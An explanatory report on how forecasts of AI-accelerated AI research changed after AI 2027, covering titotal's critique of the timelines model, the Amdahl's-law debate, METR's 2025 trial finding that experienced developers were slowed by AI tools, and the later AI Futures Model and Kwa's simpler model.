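The full model's forecast depended heavily on the speedups from AI. Lifland and Jurkovic made two versions of the model. One extended the trend in time horizons. The other, which Lifland preferred, estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench and how long closing the remaining gaps between that test and real work would then take. With Lifland's inputs, the preferred version gave a median date of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. Rerunning the code without the speedups from AI moved the median to March 2031.

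In overall forecasts that also considered factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. A group of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033.

Lifland revised both versions in May 2025 after comments from Peter Johnson, a reader. The largest change allowed for diminishing returns. In the revised model, each step of progress required doubling the total research effort to date, so faster research used up the easier discoveries sooner. This change alone delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon version and 8 months in the preferred one. With all the revisions, the medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030. None of the revisions came from new evidence about how much AI was helping researchers.

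### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal applied the rule, which describes how the multiplier grows from 2025 onward, to earlier years. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) found that the rule gave a multiplier of about 0.6x for 2022. Taken literally, this means that AI was slowing research considerably in 2022, and that the slowdown then shrank until AI began to speed research up shortly before the forecast began. This contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that the AI of 2022 to 2024 had made progress 3% to 30% faster.

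The problem arises because the rule applies constant percentage growth to the whole speedup, including the 1x that represents no effect. Extending the curve backward from 1.1x therefore eventually gives a value below 1x. titotal calculated that such a curve could pass through 1x in 2022 and 1.1x in 2025 only if the superhuman coder's multiplier were about 1.17x, which would be hardly any speedup.

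titotal also objected that the models had far too many adjustable parameters for the evidence. METR's time-horizon data contained 11 points, and the simpler version of the model used about nine parameters. titotal showed that two curves with three parameters each could fit the data almost equally well and still make completely different predictions for 2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's first reply, also in June, did not resolve the question about the multiplier. They had not had time to examine that part of the critique closely, and the effect of the speedups seemed reasonable to them intuitively. The AI Futures Project gave a full answer in December 2025, shortly before it replaced the model, in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The published rule was a bug. Lifland had meant to apply constant percentage growth only to the excess over 1x:

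multiplier = 1 + (start − 1) × ((end − 1) / (start − 1))^(share of the work done)

Under this rule, the multiplier cannot fall below 1x, however far back the rule is applied. The two rules give the same values at both ends but considerably different values in between.

| Share of the work done | Published rule | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.15x | 1.15x |
| 25% | 1.66x | 1.34x |
| 50% | 2.40x | 1.77x |
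| 75% | 3.46x | 2.76x |
| 100% | 5x | 5x |

In the earlier example, the intended rule shortens the 48 months to about 33 instead of 29. The difference was larger with Lifland's actual inputs of 1.1x and 8.5x, where the halfway multiplier fell from 3.06x to 1.87x. Fixing the bug alone delayed the median date in the time-horizon version by nine months. Together with the other corrections that titotal and Johnson had prompted, the fix moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

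The project defended the intended rule with the intuition that each doubling of the percentage gain is about equally hard, so going from a 10% speedup to 20% would take about as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. The August 2026 trend forecast relied on a similar assumption.

To test the rule, the project collected six people's estimates of the multiplier for past models, with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, set to 1x. Their combined estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was 1.09x. Running the intended rule backwards from that value roughly reproduced the estimates for earlier models. This removed the contradiction that titotal had found. But the test only compared the corrected model with people's opinions, including those of Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped make it, and the project acknowledged that it had no true values to check against.

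### The argument from Amdahl's law

Another objection, to the large multipliers themselves, was based on Amdahl's law. This rule from computer engineering limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If 10% of the work stays at its old speed, the whole process can't become more than 10 times as fast, even if the other 90% takes no time.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman, who expected AI to progress more slowly, applied the law to the scenario. Developing an AI model involves many activities, and AI will probably not become good at all of them at the same time. Newman later illustrated this with 200 activities. AI might be vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but little better than people at the last 10. If those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster, well short of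 250x or 2,000x.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection in the takeoff supplement. Amdahl's law assumes that people carry out the same tasks as before, but a better researcher can choose different ones. They described an AI that is extremely good at choosing experiments but useless at running them. Even if running experiments took up half of researchers' time and got no faster, progress could more than double, because the company would learn more from each experiment. They also expected AI-generated data to reduce the need for data from people, which critics had named as a likely bottleneck.

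This answer works better for the later milestones than for the superhuman coder. The definition of a superhuman coder only requires it to be superhuman at coding, running and monitoring experiments, and humans may still choose which experiments to run. Its 5x multiplier therefore relies on guessed gains from using compute more efficiently.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Newman that a superhuman coder, by definition, has to outperform every research engineer at every pure engineering task, including the one at which AI is weakest. A superhuman AI researcher likewise has to beat the best humans at whatever would otherwise hold research back, so an AI that left 10 activities unimproved would not have reached the milestone.

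Newman accepted this in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. But the broader definitions make the milestones harder to reach, so Newman thought they might take longer to arrive. A superhuman coder that can handle months-long projects with vague goals would have to be close to an AI with general human abilities, and a company would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help.

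Lifland thought AI's abilities would be less uneven than Newman expected. He reasoned that coding projects that take months include many steps whose results are hard to check, so an AI that could complete them should also be able to do other vague, long-running work. Newman wanted to see faster progress on such work before accepting this, because AI had done much better on tidy benchmark tasks than in practical use.

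They also lacked a complete list of what AI research involves, so nobody could estimate how much of the work AI would not speed up. The workflow Epoch AI had described covers designing, running and analyzing experiments. Newman pointed out that companies also collect data, hire experts, write new tests and build simulated environments for training. Lifland wanted to treat data collection separately and thought a full list would matter less than Newman supposed, because research taste, the key skill, carries over between areas.

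One commenter tried to make the large multipliers more intuitive by reversing them. The commenter imagined an AI company with only 300 researchers, none better than the median in the United States, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely progress far more slowly than OpenAI with the same compute, so researchers who are much faster, better and more numerous should progress far more quickly. Newman found this helpful but not decisive, since the bottlenecks might lie in activities other than thinking, writing code and analyzing data.

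Greenblatt's reply about definitions covers AI that has reached a milestone, but the timelines model also assigns large speedups to the less capable systems that come before. Those systems have weak points, so Amdahl's law applies to them. By Greenblatt's formula, with compute for experiments held fixed, the published rule's halfway multiplier of 2.4x requires a labor uplift of about 4.9x, and even the intended rule's 1.77x requires about 2.8x. If staff spend half their time on code, as in the earlier worked example, faster coding alone can't raise labor uplift above 2x. To reach either multiplier, AI would have to speed up much of the remaining work or help the company get considerably more out of its experiments, well before it could replace the company's engineers.

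## The METR trial that found a slowdown, July 2025

The estimates of the present speedup used in AI 2027 were all above 1x. Three months after the scenario came out, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

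### How the trial worked

The 16 participants contributed regularly to open-source projects that were about 10 years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour to take part.

Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs to fix or features to add. METR asked them to break up any issue that would take more than two hours. The developers then forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip afterward determined whether they could use AI on it. They had defined their tasks before they knew which ones they would do with AI, so they could not appear more productive by splitting up their work, as developers in the Copilot field experiments could.

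The developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 issues, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the strongest tools available when the trial began in February 2025. The developers reported their own working time and usually recorded their screens, which let METR check the reports.

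Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI on the issue and 0 otherwise. The forecast is a proxy for the issue's difficulty. The estimated change in time, e^β − 1, was an increase of 19%, and METR (2026) later gave the confidence interval as 2% to 39%. Dividing the average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%. By chance, the issues in the AI group were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes in the other group. The regression corrects for this difference.

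Tasks took 1.19 times as long, so the task speedup was 1/1.19, or about 0.84x. The interval runs from 0.72x to 0.98x, which only just excludes 1x. It treats the 246 issues as separate observations, so it understates the uncertainty about how a different group of 16 developers would have done.

Within this group, the result was similar under several checks. On issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own time reports. Leaving out 25 early issues that METR had randomized by a different method gave 20%. Some issues had not been through code review by the end of the study, so Becker and colleagues had to estimate how long developers would have spent on revisions. Extreme assumptions about that time moved the estimate only to 14% or 23%. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

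### Believed and measured speedup

METR also asked experts to predict the result. It told them about the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate prediction.

| Estimate | Change in completion time | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% shorter | 1.64x |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter | 1.61x |
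| Developers, before each issue | 24% shorter | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the study | 20% shorter | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% longer | 0.84x |

The machine-learning group included staff from leading AI companies, and nobody in it predicted a slowdown. The median predictions, 37.5% for the economists and 33.3% for the machine-learning experts, were somewhat lower than the averages but still far from the result.

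The developers' error is more troubling for forecasters than the experts' because the developers had done the work themselves. They thought they were working at 1.25x when the measured figure was 0.84x, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. There is no reason to expect the same error in the AI Futures Project's survey, because its respondents were judging a whole company's progress on algorithms rather than the time they spent on their own tasks. Forecasters therefore shouldn't divide the survey's median of 1.2x by the same factor, which would turn it into 0.8x.

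The developers were better at judging which issues AI would help with than at judging its average effect. AI did not slow them down on the third of issues where they had forecast the largest speedup, and the slowdown was worse where they had expected less help. Self-reports may therefore show differences between tasks even when the average is badly wrong. A rise in reported speedups over time might also reflect a real improvement, but only if people's optimism stays about the same, which this trial could not test.

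A forecaster could take two lessons from the trial. The current speedup for this kind of work may be close to 1x or below it, and surveys may show a speedup when developers have actually slowed down. METR (2025) considered the lesson about self-reports much more robust. The upper end of the measured interval for speed was close to no effect, but still far from the speedup the developers believed they had. METR also expected the misjudgment to carry over to more settings than the exact slowdown would. It considered making the finding about self-reports the headline, but decided that would play down a real measured effect that was in some tension with its own earlier research.

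### Why AI slowed these developers down

The slowdown is puzzling because the developers did not have to use AI. If they had noticed that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, and the effect would have been close to zero. Becker and colleagues' main explanation is that the developers thought AI was helping, so they kept using it on issues where it wasn't.

The developers may also have accepted some loss of speed because the work felt easier. Some said it did, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. If AI saved them effort, the time lost overstates how much worse off they were. This makes little difference to a forecast of research speed, unless staff get more done later because they are less tired.

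With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for output and checked it, and they were idle somewhat more. In the recordings that METR analyzed, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time and waiting took about 4%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code.

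Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' overoptimism, their familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of access to the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have. One developer said the AI could not identify which line of code had to stay to preserve backward compatibility in an unusual case. The trial was too small to test the explanations separately, so they called this part of their analysis speculative.

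The most disputed explanation for the slowdown was lack of practice, for which METR did not find clear evidence. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming company Twitch, objected that just one of the 16 had more than about a week's experience with it, and that using such a tool well is a different skill from asking a chatbot for help. The one developer with more experience did work faster with AI.

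The data offer limited support for Shear's view. Developers did not improve noticeably over their first 50 hours with Cursor, and leaving out the first eight issues each person completed with AI made little difference to the result. But if the skill takes hundreds of hours to learn, the trial would have missed most of the benefit, and one developer's speedup is too little evidence to tell whether it does.

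### How far the result applies

Becker and colleagues wrote that their evidence did not show that AI fails to speed up most software developers or people in other fields. They said it also did not rule out that future systems would help these same developers, or that someone could get a speedup from existing systems by using them better. They thought AI might well provide large speedups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

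The result does not transfer directly to AI companies, where engineers may work on quite different code with different tools. In *Not So Fast* (2025), Newman pointed out that AI is better suited to some of their work, such as coding a small training experiment, than to changing a mature open-source project. These engineers may also know their company's tools better and learn from colleagues who use them. A trial at Google also supports some caution about applying the slowdown to AI companies. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google software engineers a complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, a speedup of roughly 1.27x. However, the trial used only one task and the estimate was imprecise. Parts of an AI company's work may be closer to METR's setting, since engineers who maintain a large shared training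 system also have to understand old code and meet strict standards. Neither trial covered research work such as choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

### What a slowdown does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster had ignored these differences and used 0.84x as the coding uplift of an AI company. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, with half of working time spent on code:

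labor uplift = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.19) = 0.91x

AI R&D progress multiplier = 0.91^0.55 = 0.95x

The developers' own estimate of a 1.25x speedup would have given a multiplier of about 1.06x. AI 2027's panel showed 1.13x for April 2025 and 1.21x for August, so even the developers' mistaken estimate implied less acceleration than the scenario did.

The effect on the forecast date would have been small. In the earlier example, where a superhuman coder is 48 months away at the 2024 pace, the published rule in the AI 2027 timelines model gives about 29 months from a starting multiplier of 1.15x and about 31 months from 0.95x. The date depends much more on the 5x multiplier assigned to the superhuman coder, and a trial of early-2025 tools had little bearing on that number. The rule that Lifland had intended to use cannot start below 1x.

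A stronger reason for the trial to affect forecasts was what it suggested about AI's abilities. METR had recently reported that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, and the issues in the trial took about two hours on average. If AI could do work of that length by itself, it seems odd that it did not save experts any time.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that AI agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to these issues. The agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a maintainer could not accept the work as it was. The human times in METR's earlier research also came mostly from people who didn't know the code. The forecaster Peter Wildeford noted that METR had found contractors 5 to 18 times slower than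 maintainers at fixing issues. An AI that matches a contractor on a two-hour task may therefore be of little use to a maintainer, who might do the task in a few minutes.

The version of the AI 2027 timelines model that Lifland preferred added time for the gaps between the RE-Bench tests and real work. A forecaster who concluded from the trial that these gaps were wider than expected would have had to add more time, which could have moved the forecast date later by much more than the two months that came from changing the starting multiplier. The trial did not show how much time to add, because it measured the effect of giving people AI tools, not how far AI was from doing the whole job.

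### How forecasters reacted

Kokotajlo called the trial very important and wrote that it had "lengthened my timelines somewhat", but did not say by how much. Newman thought the result did not refute the idea of a software explosion like the one in AI 2027, but that strong feedback loops in AI progress might be further away than expected.

METR said the gap between believed and measured speedup had made it more pessimistic about using simple employee surveys to track the acceleration of research inside AI companies, as some people had proposed. This was a problem for forecasters, who had few other sources on what was happening inside the companies. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but had trouble with developers who did not want to work without AI.

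Three forecasters later gave figures for how their views had changed that summer, but their forecasts concern different milestones. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Earlier value | New value | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, July 2025 | median date for AGI | 2031 | 2033 | corrections to the timelines model, and "downlift" |
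| Kokotajlo, August 2025 | median date for AGI | 2028 | end of 2029 | broad agreement with Greenblatt's argument |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | chance of full automation of AI R&D by the start of 2029 | about 25% | about 15% | slower growth in time horizons than had seemed possible |

The first two rows come from the forecast history in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Of the three changes, only Lifland's is linked to the slowdown. "Downlift" means negative uplift, and given the date it almost certainly refers to METR's result. The history does not show how much of the two-year delay came from the trial and how much from the corrections. The corrections could explain much of it, because they had already moved the medians of both versions of the timelines model at least a year later.

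For Kokotajlo, the history quotes a message recommending Greenblatt's argument and does not mention the trial. The earlier comment suggests that the trial contributed to the change of more than a year, but there is no way to tell how much.

Greenblatt set out that argument in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which also does not discuss the trial. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours by the summer. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical trend, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days, but there was no large jump. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, AI would succeed 80% of the time on month-long tasks in about four years, and Greenblatt thought automation might begin to speed up AI research substantially around then.

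A measured slowdown in early 2025 is consistent with this forecast because Greenblatt did not expect AI to speed up research much yet. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of full automation by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Most of the change was in the probability of very early dates, which depended on AI progress speeding up soon.

### The August 2025 forecasting pilot

In August 2025 METR published the results of a survey it had conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. METR asked 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029.

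The question measured progress by effective compute. Participants had to estimate the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown a thousandfold in those six years, for example, it would have to grow at least a thousandfold again in two.

Effective compute includes gains from larger training runs, so the question concerned overall progress, and a threefold acceleration requires an AI R&D progress multiplier well above 3x. If software accounts for half of progress and training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, the multiplier has to reach 5x:

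overall progress = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3x

AI 2027 gave this value to the superhuman coder of March 2027, and the much larger multipliers later in the scenario would easily meet the question's criterion by the end of 2028.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They thought rapid acceleration was most likely in the improvements companies make to a model after its main training run.

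METR then asked how the answers would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%. Assuming scores above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference to either group because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

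Participants gave no sign of using evidence about productivity in these answers. All the conditions concerned what AI could do on its own or whether it could replace researchers, not a measured speedup of people working with AI. In the explanations METR quoted, participants discussed RE-Bench, and one cited Owen's interviews with AI researchers, but none mentioned METR's trial or any other study of developers. METR quoted only a few explanations, so some participants may have considered such evidence.

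With only 18 participants, the medians are a rough guide at best. METR warned that some of the combined figures were fragile because individual answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, and that participants may have understood the threefold acceleration in different ways. Participants were also not asked how much AI was already affecting the speed of research, so two who both answered 20% could have disagreed about whether it was speeding research up or slowing it down.

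## The AI Futures Model and its longer timelines, December 2025

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines model behind AI 2027 with the AI Futures Model. The old model took guesses at the current AI R&D progress multiplier and the multiplier of the superhuman coder, and joined them with a smooth curve. The new model starts with coding uplift and calculates the multiplier from it. AI fully automates coding about 3 to 5 years later in the new model than in the old one. Lifland's estimate of the current multiplier was about 1.1x in both models, so it explains almost none of the delay.

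### How coding uplift becomes faster progress

The model measures AI capability by effective compute, so the modelers first had to estimate the level at which AI becomes an Automated Coder. In the simulation, AI reaches this level when a company with no human coders, using 5% of its compute to run the AI, could progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The modelers extended the trend in METR's time horizons until it reached a length they thought sufficient for an Automated Coder. Lifland's median for that length was about 125 years of human work, and Kokotajlo's was lower. Kwa thought that even three years was far more than AI would need before experiments and research taste, rather than coding, became the bottleneck.

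The model then calculates how much AI helps on the way to the Automated Coder. The share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effective compute grows by successive factors of ten, and reaches 100% at that milestone.

Human and AI work on each task add up, and a production function combines the tasks:

coding labor = (average over tasks of (human labor + AI labor)^−2)^(−1/2)

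The negative exponents mean that a shortage of work on one task holds back the total, and extra work on other tasks makes up for only a little of it. People therefore move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI does its own tasks so cheaply that they never hold anything up, the formula simplifies to

coding uplift = 1 / (1 − share automated)^1.5

This has the same form as Davidson's 2023 formula for automated research, in which the exponent lay between 1 and 3.

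The result is a parallel uplift, because it expresses AI's help as extra coders. The model takes roughly its square root to get a serial uplift. It then combines serial coding labor with the compute available for experiments, in a second function where neither can fully replace the other. Multiplying by research taste gives the company's research effort, which determines how fast software improves:

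growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

When β is positive, further improvements become harder to find as software gets better. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which lets AI automate more coding tasks, and the calculation repeats.

In the production function, the coding tasks that AI cannot do limit the gains from automating the rest. This applies a version of Newman's argument from Amdahl's law to the period before full automation.

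### Where the present uplift enters

The model's website gave a median estimate of present coding uplift equivalent to having 1.6 times as many software engineers, plus the staff needed to coordinate them. When Kwa used that figure in a discussion, Lifland replied that it was out of date. A last-minute change had raised the parameter to 1.8, and nobody had updated the text.

The square root of 1.8 is about 1.34, so AI's help was equivalent to every coder working 34% faster. Lifland put the resulting AI R&D progress multiplier at 1.1x. The conversion in the earlier example, with coding taking up half of working time, gives a similar multiplier of 1.08x.

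The time-horizon trend fixes the point where the logistic curve reaches 100%, and the estimate of present uplift fixes a second point, which determines how steep the curve is. With a higher present uplift, AI provides more help along the way, so the company reaches an Automated Coder sooner, although the effective compute needed is the same.

A simplified calculation shows the size of this effect. It assumes that automated tasks never hold up the others, leaves out research taste, and keeps experiment compute fixed. It uses the model's default ceiling of 105% for the logistic curve, so the curve can reach 100%. "Halfway" means half the remaining factors of ten in effective compute.

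| | Present uplift of 1.2x | Present uplift of 1.8x |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coding tasks automated now | 11% | 32% |
| Share automated halfway to the Automated Coder | 64% | 79% |
| Parallel coding uplift halfway | 4.6x | 10x |
| Serial coding uplift halfway | 2.2x | 3.2x |
| AI R&D progress multiplier halfway | 1.3x | 1.4x |

The two starting values differ by half, but the halfway multipliers are close together because each conversion shrinks the gap. Both multipliers are well below those from the AI 2027 model. With Lifland's inputs, that model gave 3.06x halfway to the superhuman coder under the published rule and 1.87x after its bug was fixed.

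### The evidence behind 1.8x

Only some of the model's parameters rest on data, and the AI Futures Project described the others as intuitive guesses. Its announcement of the model cited two studies of how much AI was helping people, both in one footnote. One was an Anthropic survey in which researchers claimed productivity gains of more than 100%. The other was METR's July 2025 trial, cited for its finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In the announcement, the project did not calculate the 1.8x figure from either study.

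METR's trial was therefore a reason to distrust self-reports, and its measured task speedup of 0.84x was not an input to the model. The model could not have used that number anyway, because AI labor can only add to human labor in its production function, so coding uplift never falls below 1x. The function also leaves out the time people spend writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it, which took up part of the working day in the trial. One of the model's developers thought a more detailed account of how people delegate to AI and review its work would be more accurate, but the team had not worked one out in time.

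The model's value of 1.8x is much lower than the survey answers would suggest if the researchers meant that they worked twice as fast. Under the square-root rule, a serial uplift of 2x would correspond to a parallel uplift of about 4x. The trial supports using a lower value than the survey answers would suggest, but it does not establish how much lower.

METR's time horizons influenced the forecast far more than METR's trial did. The model used them to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo was uneasy about relying on them so heavily. His parameters assumed that the growth of time horizons would speed up. Assuming plain exponential growth instead, with his other parameters unchanged, moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extend if someone had run a high-quality study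 of it every six months for the past few years. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project built a version of the model anchored to uplift.

Readers of the announcement challenged the estimate of AI's current speedup as both too high and too low. One doubted that AI had meaningfully sped up research, since AI capabilities had begun to improve faster about 18 months before coding tools became good enough to help. Lifland answered that a multiplier of 1.1x already reflected this. Another asked why code that nobody would have written by hand should not count as a productivity gain if it let researchers run more experiments. Kwa had raised the same issue as an uncertainty about the model, citing Greenblatt's view that AI wrote more than 70% of Anthropic's code by October 2025 but that most of this code had low value. The model treats AI as a substitute for human work on a fixed set of tasks, so it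 leaves out the value of additional tasks that people take on because AI makes them easy.

### Why coding automation moved back

To explain the delay, the project compared single runs of the old and new models with every parameter set to Lifland's median. The version of the AI 2027 model that extrapolated time horizons predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model predicted one in December 2031. The project then broke down the roughly five-year gap between January 2027 and December 2031 by cause.

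| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameters, mostly for the trend in time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Treating experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The two years in the second row arose because the old model, as first published, left out diminishing returns to software research and gave much larger multipliers to AI systems between the present and the superhuman coder. About half of the difference in multipliers came from the bug that titotal's critique had exposed. The other half came from the old model's rule for setting them, which was more optimistic than the new production function even without the bug.

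Some of the delay therefore predated December. Lifland had allowed for diminishing returns in May 2025, and corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson had already moved the median of the time-horizon version by more than two years. The five-year comparison starts from the model as the project published it in April, so someone who had followed the corrections would have seen a smaller change.

New evidence accounts for much less of the change in timelines, and the AI Futures Project said that better modeling had changed its views more. The project attributed about 0.6 years to time horizons at an 80% success rate, which had grown more slowly than the old parameters predicted. This comparison left out a strong result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% success rate, which would have suggested shorter timelines. No row of the table comes from a new measurement of how much AI was helping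 researchers.

The two models differed on how much AI would help once it could do half or three quarters of the coding. No study in April 2025 could have measured this effect.

### The model's output and its authors' views

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a clarification after several newspapers had misreported the revision. Some had compared 2027, the year the authors thought most likely when they wrote the scenario, with a date the new model produced from median parameters. If a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year can be well before its median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Some articles also presented results from Lifland's parameters, which the website showed by default, as Kokotajlo's view.

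The authors' own forecasts adjust the model's output for things it leaves out. For the Automated Coder, the new model gave Lifland a median of late 2030. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. The model gave Kokotajlo 2029, and he also added a year, despite his intuition that the Automated Coder was less than five years away.

| Forecast | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 |
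|---|---|---|
| Model run with Lifland's median parameters, superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028 | December 2031 |
| Lifland's own median, full coding automation | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo's own median, full coding automation | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland's own median, AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo's own median, AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |

The authors' medians for coding moved by about two years, less than the model's output did. Lifland had not fully trusted the April model, and his own forecast was already later than the model's. The comparison slightly understates the change, since the April figures are for the superhuman coder and the later ones are for the Automated Coder, which does not have to be as efficient.

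According to the history in the clarification, Lifland moved his AGI forecast to 2035 in November 2025, after early results from the new model. That same month, Kokotajlo gave a reason based on evidence, remarking that events seemed to be running somewhat slower than the scenario. Neither mentioned a productivity study then, although Lifland had cited "downlift" for his earlier move in July.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of the delay, moving Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. The reasons again included evidence about what AI could do by itself, namely a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements and results for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

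### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa reduced these to 8 after about 15 hours of work. Kwa mainly objected to the larger model's sensitivity to time horizons. Changing a single parameter, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa left time horizons out and suggested that even rough estimates of uplift would give a narrower range of dates.

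The simpler model does not separate coding from research taste. It has one share, f, of all AI R&D tasks that AI can automate, and people work only on the rest:

labor uplift (parallel) = 1 / (1 − f)

research output = (human labor / (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ

The first line is Amdahl's law with automated tasks taking no time. Kwa assumed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. Like the model's other parameter values, this range was an educated guess based on existing forecasts and asking around. Because f cannot be negative, this model cannot represent a slowdown either.

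Kwa's exponent on labor, α, is roughly 0.1 to 0.3 and applies to parallel labor. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 applies to serial labor. Under the square-root rule, it is equivalent to about 0.28 on parallel labor, which is near the top of Kwa's range. The AI Futures Model turns a parallel coding uplift of 1.8x into a multiplier of 1.1x, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.16.

With an uplift of 1.6x and an exponent of 0.2, both near the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI makes research about 1.10x as fast. The extremes of the ranges give 1.03x and 1.23x. The two models therefore give nearly the same current multiplier, although one starts from coding alone and the other from all research work. At an exponent of 0.2, even 99% automation, a parallel uplift of 100x, would make research about 2.5x as fast. But the choice of exponent has little effect on Kwa's forecast date, because automated labor and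 compute both grow quickly and both contribute to progress.

METR gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. Kwa used 99% because f approaches 100% in the model but never reaches it, which is one of three deliberately cautious assumptions. The other two are that extra work on one task cannot make up at all for a shortage on another, and that capability growth does not automatically speed up as time horizons lengthen. One choice favors earlier dates, because Kwa's formula implies that unlimited compute could produce unlimited progress even with a fixed amount of labor.

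The present uplift affects these timelines less than the steepness of the automation curve does. Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing 5x a year and compute 2.6x, so effective compute was growing 13x a year. Moving from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 times as much effective compute on the steepest curve and 67 times as much on the shallowest. If growth stayed at 13x a year, going from 37.5% to 99% automation would take about three years on the steepest curve and more than eight on the shallowest. Starting from 50% automation instead of 25%, which means a present uplift of 2x instead of 1.33x, would save only about 8 to 22 months. Kwa's own sensitivity analysis also found that the starting share mattered much less than the steepness of the curve or how quickly software improvements become harder to find.

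A forecaster would learn more from two comparable measurements of uplift a year apart than from one very precise measurement, because the change between the two gives an estimate of the steepness and not just the starting point.

### How thin the evidence was

Kwa put this argument to Lifland, assuming that uplift was 1.6x at the start of 2026, so that AI could automate 37.5% of the work, and that it could automate at most 20% a year earlier. Such a fast rise implies a steep curve, so Kwa concluded that AI would reach 95% automation of AI R&D by the time it had a time horizon of 14 years, far short of Lifland's 125. Kwa therefore thought that dates as late as 2049 for the Automated Coder deserved less weight.

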